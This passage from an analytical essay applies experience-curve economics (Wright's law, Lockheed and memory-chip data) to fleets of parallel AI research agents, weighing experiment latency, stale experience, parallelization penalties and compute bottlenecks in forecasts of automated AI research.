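Copies that belong to one developer should share what they learn better than rival chip makers do, and may be more like IBM's plants. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who said that a breakthrough at one plant quickly reached the others, and that the plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, regularly compared the causes of faulty chips.

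Sharing results would be useful even if copies learned from each other only as much as rival firms do. If a thousand copies run one experiment each, and every copy learns about 0.3 as much from another's result as from its own, each has the equivalent of about 300 results. On an 80% curve, a copy's cost per finding would then be 47% higher than with all thousand results, but 84% lower than with only one.

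Knowledge passed less easily from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found carry-over in only two of the seven generations, and it was weak in both. This gives little support to firms' argument that making memory chips taught them skills they would need for later products.

### Experience or the passage of time

Cost may also fall for reasons unrelated to a producer's own output, such as better machines or science from elsewhere. These improvements usually come with time, and when output grows exponentially, the effect of time on cost is very hard to separate from the effect of cumulative output.

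Suppose output grows at a continuous rate g per year. After many years, cumulative output is roughly proportional to e^(gt), so Wright's law gives

cost ∝ e^(−bgt)

When output grows by a constant percentage each year, an experience curve predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The same would happen if time alone lowered the cost. For example, if output doubles every year and cost falls by 20% a year, the data fit an 80% experience curve and a rule of "20% cheaper every year" equally well.

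Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared rules for predicting the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year did almost as well. They also found that output tends to grow exponentially, in which case the two rules agree.

Wright's law and the time rule give different predictions once output stops growing. If output in the example levels off, cumulative output grows by 50% in the next year and 33% in the year after, so Wright's law predicts that cost falls by 12% and then 9%, while the time rule still predicts 20% each year. Lockheed's uneven production was useful because it helps distinguish the two rules. When Benkard added calendar time to the ordinary experience curve, the fit implied that the technology had got worse each year, so he rejected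 that model. Regular production can also hide forgetting. Benkard notes that the same data could fit 20% learning with no forgetting, or 25% learning with 5% forgetting.

Studies of memory chips have had mixed results when they controlled for time. Irwin and Klenow report that an earlier study by Gruber found no significant learning after controlling for time and current output. Their own simple fits of price against world output still showed learning when they controlled for time.

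Falling costs can also raise cumulative output, because a product that gets cheaper for reasons other than experience sells more. Similarly, cheaper computing would let a laboratory run more experiments even if its researchers learned nothing from them. Lafond and colleagues note that governments have often treated greater output as the cause of lower costs, and have supported an industry in order to push it down its curve.

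AI research has all of these problems at once. The number of experiments is growing quickly, computing is getting cheaper and developers keep releasing better models. The recent gains on TasteVal came with new models. If a laboratory plotted its agents' efficiency against its cumulative results over the same period, it would get an impressive curve even if no agent had learned anything from an earlier project.

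### When experience goes stale

Benkard's formula also describes a research fleet whose old results lose their relevance. Suppose n results arrive each month and a share d of the existing stock goes stale. The stock stops growing when the monthly loss, d times the stock, equals n. It therefore levels off at

useful stock = n / d

For the L-1011, d was 0.04, so the stock would level off at 25 months' production. That is about 88 planes' worth of experience at 42 planes a year, but only about 8 at 4 planes a year. This helps explain how a factory that had built more than 150 planes could have become less efficient.

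Suppose a tenth of a fleet's experience goes stale each month. A thousand copies that get 72,000 results a month would level off at 720,000 useful results, and would be 72% of the way there after a year if they started from nothing. Once the total levelled off, running the same number of experiments every month would only keep their skill from declining. Doubling the number of copies would double the stock of useful results, which on an 80% curve gives a one-time 20% reduction in the cost per finding. The fleet would have to keep growing for the cost to keep falling.

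Slow results can also be worth less, because the methods they test can go out of date before the results arrive. If a result loses a fraction d of its value each month, starting when a researcher chooses the experiment, then a result that takes L months arrives with (1 − d)^L of its value left.

| Latency | 4% stale per month | 10% stale per month | 25% stale per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
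| 6 days | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 90 days | 88% | 73% | 42% |
| 133 days | 83% | 63% | 28% |

For experiments that take hours or days, the loss is small at any of these rates. The loss matters for training runs that take several months, where a laboratory may learn a lot about a recipe it no longer plans to use.

Nobody has measured d for AI research, and it surely differs between kinds of experience. Knowing the best learning rate for a particular model may be useless as soon as the laboratory changes the model, while the habit of suspecting a perfect score should last much longer. Benkard reports that aircraft makers avoid changing their production process, even to improve it, because changes disrupt the workers' routines. AI researchers can't protect their experience that way because their job is to change the methods.

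A faster fleet may make its own experience become obsolete sooner. Suppose methods change because of new findings rather than the passage of time. Twice as many copies then produce results twice as quickly, but also make old results obsolete twice as quickly. Both n and d double, so the stock of relevant experience, n / d, stays the same. In practice, some lessons survive a change of methods, so d probably rises with n, but less than proportionally.

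However, losing part of the stock of experience has a limited effect on cost. Lockheed lost 30% of its stock when it moved to a new version of its plane, and on an 80% curve a loss of that size raises the cost by 12%. Benkard's curve is steeper. Once he allowed for forgetting, doubling the retained experience lowered labour by 35% to 40%, so a 30% loss raises labour by 25% to 30%.

### A thousand results at once

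In Wright's law, cost depends only on how many units have been made, so the formula gives a thousand simultaneous results the same value as a thousand successive ones. Factory data can't fully test this, because factories work only partly in parallel, but they do offer some evidence. An L-1011 took 7 to 15 months to build. At the peak rate of 42 a year, Lockheed must have had roughly 25 to 50 planes under construction at once, and it started most of them before finishing the ones just before them. Its early costs still fell along a typical experience curve.

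But workers can learn from a plane before it is finished. Benkard's model adds experience only when a plane is complete, and he suspects this is why it fits the first ten planes less well than the rest. A fitter who has trouble with one door can do better on the next plane a week later. A researcher can sometimes learn early too, from the first part of a loss curve, but often has to wait for the evaluation.

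Factory workers do nearly the same job on each plane, so each one gives them more practice. They also don't choose what to build next based on the last plane. Google's robot arms learned in similar conditions. Each doubling of the data cut their failure rate by about 42% on average, although the attempts arrived in only about five large rounds. When the task is fixed and the attempts vary widely, a learner can move far along the experience curve with results that arrive simultaneously.

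For research, the answer depends more on what the thousand experiments are. If they all repeat one comparison, Arrow's point about repeated problems applies, and those after the first few dozen add hardly anything. If they test a thousand different ideas that someone could have listed in advance, researchers could learn nearly as much by running them all at once as by running them one after another, though less than from a series in which early results suggest new ideas. Working in sequence is not always better, however, because a lone researcher can get stuck, as the single agent on Parameter Golf did.

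No one appears to have published an experience curve for research agents in 2025 or 2026. Such a curve would show how cost per useful finding, or skill on new problems, changes with the number of results an agent or fleet has seen. The closest is the formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to workers and hours, but it describes progress on one problem at a time. Each competition started afresh, so the formula doesn't measure whether the agents became better researchers.

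A proper test would have to vary results and rounds separately. Researchers could have four groups of agents, all running the same model, gather either 1,000 or 10,000 results in either 10 or 100 rounds. They would then clear the agents' contexts, except for a shared log of fixed length, and measure the GPU-hours each group needs on unfamiliar problems. If ten times as many results reduced the GPU-hours needed but ten times as many rounds didn't, results would be the right unit for the curve. At ten hours per round, the groups with 100 rounds would take about six weeks to gather their results.

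## Whether copies make up for slow experiments

Nobody has yet varied the number of results and the number of rounds separately, so forecasts of how fast automated researchers will gain experience rely on arguments and models. Two common arguments lead to opposite conclusions.

### The argument for a slow gain

1. Good judgment about experiments comes mostly from seeing results.
2. The results that matter most take days or months to arrive.
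3. Researchers often can't choose an experiment until earlier ones have reported.
4. Extra copies can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each one waits for the last.

If all four claims are true, a fleet's judgment improves only as fast as it can complete series of experiments in which each depends on the last, and a thousand copies have little advantage over ten.

The performance of recent models gives some reason to doubt that a fleet of copies needs experimental results of its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of how well people and models make decisions about AI research. Claude models from 2025 beat the human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. The improvement came with a new model, so developers may be able to improve models' research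 judgment through ordinary training. But that training draws on existing results, which go out of date, so somebody still has to run new experiments.

Tom Davidson disputes the importance of large runs in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of experiments anyone could run near that size has fallen over the past ten years. He argues that progress would have slowed down if it depended on such experiments.

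However, some improvements may only work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They describe an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A researcher limited to small runs would never see what the better algorithm is worth. Cunningham and colleagues add that this pattern may not be permanent. Developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more computing power every year, and a laboratory with a fixed amount might find methods that work in small ones.

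Parallel copies of an AI researcher can avoid some of the waiting by guessing at results, using a surrogate for a slow experiment, or testing many combinations at once. These methods help least when researchers would get a new idea only after seeing a surprising result.

Copies can also shorten a chain of experiments indirectly, by finding ways to make each experiment faster. If a better algorithm reaches the same loss with half the arithmetic, a ten-hour run takes about five hours on the same GPU, and 144 rounds fit into a month instead of 72. Trammell thinks only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten a chain in this way. But finding such advances also takes rounds of experiments, and a laboratory may prefer to use the saved computation to train a larger model.

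### The argument for a fast gain

1. Most useful experiments are short or don't depend on each other.
2. Copies can pool their results almost at once.
3. A fleet can therefore gain many careers' worth of experience in months.

The evidence for short experiments comes mostly from tasks that researchers picked because they give quick scores. Cunningham and colleagues cite some broader evidence from OpenAI, an estimate that only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which are the longest, and the rest went to experiments. The estimate doesn't show how long those experiments took or how many had to wait for others. If a laboratory's agents learn faster from quick experiments, it also has a reason to favour questions that such experiments can answer, though it will still need to know whether a recipe works at full size.

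A result can reach a thousand copies in seconds, but the copies have to coordinate to use it well. Trammell says that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, divide up the promising directions and combine their work. Copies of one model also share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

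Trammell still thinks copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. He says AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, but thinks developers should eventually be able to make them more varied.

The argument also assumes that experience grows with the number of results rather than the number of rounds of experiments. Google's work with robot arms supports this for a fixed task, but nobody has shown it for choosing experiments. The argument further assumes that every copy has a GPU.

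### A month with a thousand copies

However many copies a laboratory runs, its computing power limits how many results they can get:

results per month ≤ available GPU-hours per month / GPU-hours per result

Suppose 1,000 copies, each with its own GPU, run ten-hour experiments. The GPUs provide 720,000 hours a month, enough for 72 rounds of 1,000 experiments, or 72,000 results. At an efficiency of 0.8, about what Ning and colleagues measured for ten specialists, the fleet gets 57,600 results. It can still complete 72 rounds if the loss comes from some copies being idle, but only about 58 if queues delay every experiment.

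The table changes one assumption at a time. It keeps efficiency at 0.8 unless the number of GPUs limits it to a lower value, and it assumes that delays don't reduce the number of rounds. The last two columns use the earlier example of a human career with 15,000 results in 1,500 rounds.

| Change | Results per month | Rounds per month | Careers, counting results | Careers, counting rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
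| None | 57,600 | 72 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| One-hour experiments | 576,000 | 720 | 38 | 0.5 |
| Six-day experiments | 4,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Eight GPUs per experiment | 9,000 at most | 72 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Only 100 GPUs | 7,200 at most | 72 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 copies, still 1,000 GPUs | 72,000 at most | 72 | 4.8 | 0.05 |

Running ten times as many copies increases the number of results by at most a quarter, because the GPUs are already busy most of the time. Cutting each experiment from ten hours to one multiplies both results and rounds by ten. A laboratory may not need 1,000 copies to keep 1,000 GPUs busy. About 90 could be enough if each manages about eleven experiments at once, which the agents in the Athanor campaign had time to do.

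Copies also use computing power, and a GPU can't run their experiments while it is running the copies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months.

These totals include duplicates. In 200 trials on Parameter Golf, ten identical agents covered the equivalent of about 41 distinct ideas, and ten specialists covered about 135. At the same rates, 57,600 results would cover roughly 12,000 ideas for identical copies and 39,000 for specialists. The true numbers would probably be lower, because new ideas get harder to find once thousands have been tested. With ten-hour experiments, a month of work by identical copies might produce nearly four careers' worth of results but less than one career's worth of distinct ideas.

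### The parallelization penalty

Growth models usually represent the difficulty of parallel research with an exponent, λ. If N researchers work at once, progress per year is proportional to N^λ. With λ at 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 for the whole economy, along with a second number, β = 2.4, for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The steady growth rate of technology is then

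λ × (growth rate of researchers) / β

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

A thousand times as many researchers make progress 178 times as fast if λ is 0.75, but only 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4, which is a very harsh penalty. The right value is hard to determine because growth data don't clearly separate the penalty for working in parallel from the rising difficulty of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also discusses a penalty that gets worse as the number of AI researchers grows, because they might divide up the most parallelizable tasks first and leave the less parallelizable ones for later copies.

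Similar models underlie the case for very fast AI progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, better software could produce still better software fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), growth in such a model keeps accelerating if λ/β is greater than 1. It warns that the model assumes only thinking improves AI, and that leaving out experiments makes its growth estimates too high, while holding compute fixed makes them too low.

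In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), exponential growth also requires the number of copies to keep increasing, even if each copy becomes more capable. The paper treats efficiency gains as population growth for AI researchers, since models that need less compute let the same chips run more copies.

This kind of penalty does not account for how long an experiment takes. For any positive λ, the model allows any amount of progress in five minutes if there are enough researchers, even though a ten-hour experiment would not have finished by then.

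### Trammell's model

Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, replaces this assumption with a ceiling. In his model, effective research equals the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw research input, such as the number of researchers. The other is parallelization technology, which includes everything needed to divide up the work, carry it out, coordinate it and put the results together. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one of his examples. He describes three cases:

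- **Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs.** The usual models still apply, and an explosion is as fast as they predict.
- **It outpaces technology as a whole but lags behind research inputs.** There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- **It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

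In a simplified example, technology is at level T and its growth rate is effective research divided by T, because ideas get harder to find. Automation makes the raw research input grow as T². The input and the ceiling start out equal.

| Parallelization technology grows as | Growth rate once T has quadrupled |
|---|---|
| T² | 4 times the original |
| T^1.5 | 2 times the original |
| T | The same as at the start |

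Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research. Trammell says the question has barely been studied, and he doesn't claim that parallelization limits will prevent or even delay an explosion. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than these limits have. Automation could change that by increasing the number of researchers much faster than before.

A better shared log can raise his ceiling by letting more copies work together without repeating each other's work, and a faster chip can raise it by shortening every round. An estimate of the ceiling would therefore not show how much of the limit comes from slow experiments and how much from poor coordination.

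Trammell treats better research taste as a separate way for automation to speed up research, and thinks AI systems could develop it much faster than people do. But if taste grows mainly with rounds of experiments, slow experiments would limit how fast the copies' taste improves as well as the work they do in parallel.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

A 2025 thought experiment compares three imaginary companies to estimate the gain from automation. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has the same total compute but a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's time and staff, and all its researchers are world-class. It represents a company with 200,000 AI copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person.

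Most people would expect SlowCorp to struggle. The argument's author guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its own time. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and the author's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra researchers and thinking time would become less useful at NormalCorp's size.

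One reply is that companies adapt to the resources they have. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher but only a week to use them, which is too short for a normal pretraining run. A company that had always worked under these limits would have automated its sweeps and learned to finish its largest runs in a day, so it would do much better than one that suddenly lost most of its time and staff. The gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is therefore weaker evidence of the value of extra researchers.

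Another reply is that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, which makes a tenfold gain more likely than a 20-fold one. The argument's defenders answer that the copies are also 50 times faster. With a penalty exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers helps only about as much as a fivefold increase in speed, but the penalty doesn't reduce the gain from the copies' own speed.

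The comparison between AutomatedCorp and NormalCorp is more useful for estimating the value of extra thought than the value of extra experience. If AutomatedCorp literally had 50 times as much time, it could complete 3,600 rounds of ten-hour experiments while NormalCorp completed 72 in a month. A real fleet that thinks 50 times as fast would still have to wait ten hours for each result, so it would complete at most 72 rounds in the same month.

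### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Davidson examines a related objection, that AI progress will run out of computing power for experiments. A common way to make this precise is to write the pace of progress as

pace = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute, L is the amount of thinking and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Both K and L are 1 today. If ρ is negative, more thinking can't raise the pace above a fixed limit while compute stays the same. The middle column below comes from the same formula.

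| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI used a value of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion could end early. Davidson thinks the figure for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways to use the workers they have. He suggests that AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years.

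That may be too fast if they have to test the new way of working, because only about 17 rounds of ten-hour experiments fit in a week.

Davidson also argues that the real limit is the number of experiments, not the amount of compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. This is his most relevant point for a research fleet, because it means the fleet can get more results per month. The fleet can also use the efficiency gain to finish each experiment sooner and run more rounds.

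He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, which he defines as software improvements alone raising effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. Forethought presents the analysis as a rough research note. Because K is a quantity of compute, the formula does not distinguish between a thousand results in one round and a thousand results in sequence.

### What laboratories have seen so far

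In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. This is some evidence against a very large speed-up by mid-2026, but it doesn't show what was holding research back. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, and faster experiments would not remove it.

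Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to speeding itself up without extra people or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is more than 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1.
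- **The research gain from a better model.** This is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests.
- **The capability gain from better algorithms.** They estimate it at 6.5 on the same scale.

The research gain therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably even further below the threshold. But they also think the gain is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

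They list labour, data and several kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks, but not latency. Suppose two laboratories have 1,000 GPUs each. The first runs ten-hour experiments on one GPU each. The second spreads each experiment over ten GPUs and finishes in an hour, assuming no loss of efficiency. Both get 72,000 results a month from the same GPU-hours, but the first completes 72 successive rounds and the second 720. Both have the same experimental compute in the model, so it would not show any advantage from faster rounds.

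*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) comes closer, because it proposes measuring the length of a development cycle. It examines whether a small improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next cycle. If each improvement is 50% larger than the last, improvements grow about 7.6-fold over five cycles. Five cycles take five months if each lasts a month, and two and a half years if each lasts six months. But a development cycle contains many experiments, so its length doesn't show how long each one took or which had to wait.

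### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers at Epoch AI have called for experiments to replace some of this modelling. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how much each researcher discovers, and testing how well improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones. Both would help show whether a fleet of copies can learn what it needs from small experiments.

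Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers would measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time and note when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Past improvements to NanoGPT's training could also provide evidence. People could have found them at the same time if they work just as well without each other, but probably had to find them in order if each depends on the ones before.

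In a first result on this problem, Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found cheap improvements early but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agent result comes from a single run and shows the effect of spending more, not of adding copies. Still, a fleet of copies with the same blind spots might also level off early, even if its results arrived without delay.

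None of these tests changes latency alone, but a laboratory could do that by delaying scores. Suppose each experiment takes an hour. One fleet has 100 copies and sees every score immediately. Another has 1,000 copies, but after each experiment a copy must wait nine hours for the score before starting another. Both fleets get 100 results an hour on average and use the same number of GPU-hours for their experiments. After a month, each would have 72,000 results, the first fleet in 720 rounds and the second in 72. The laboratory could then compare how well the two fleets choose experiments on unfamiliar problems when each has only a fixed-length log of its month's work.
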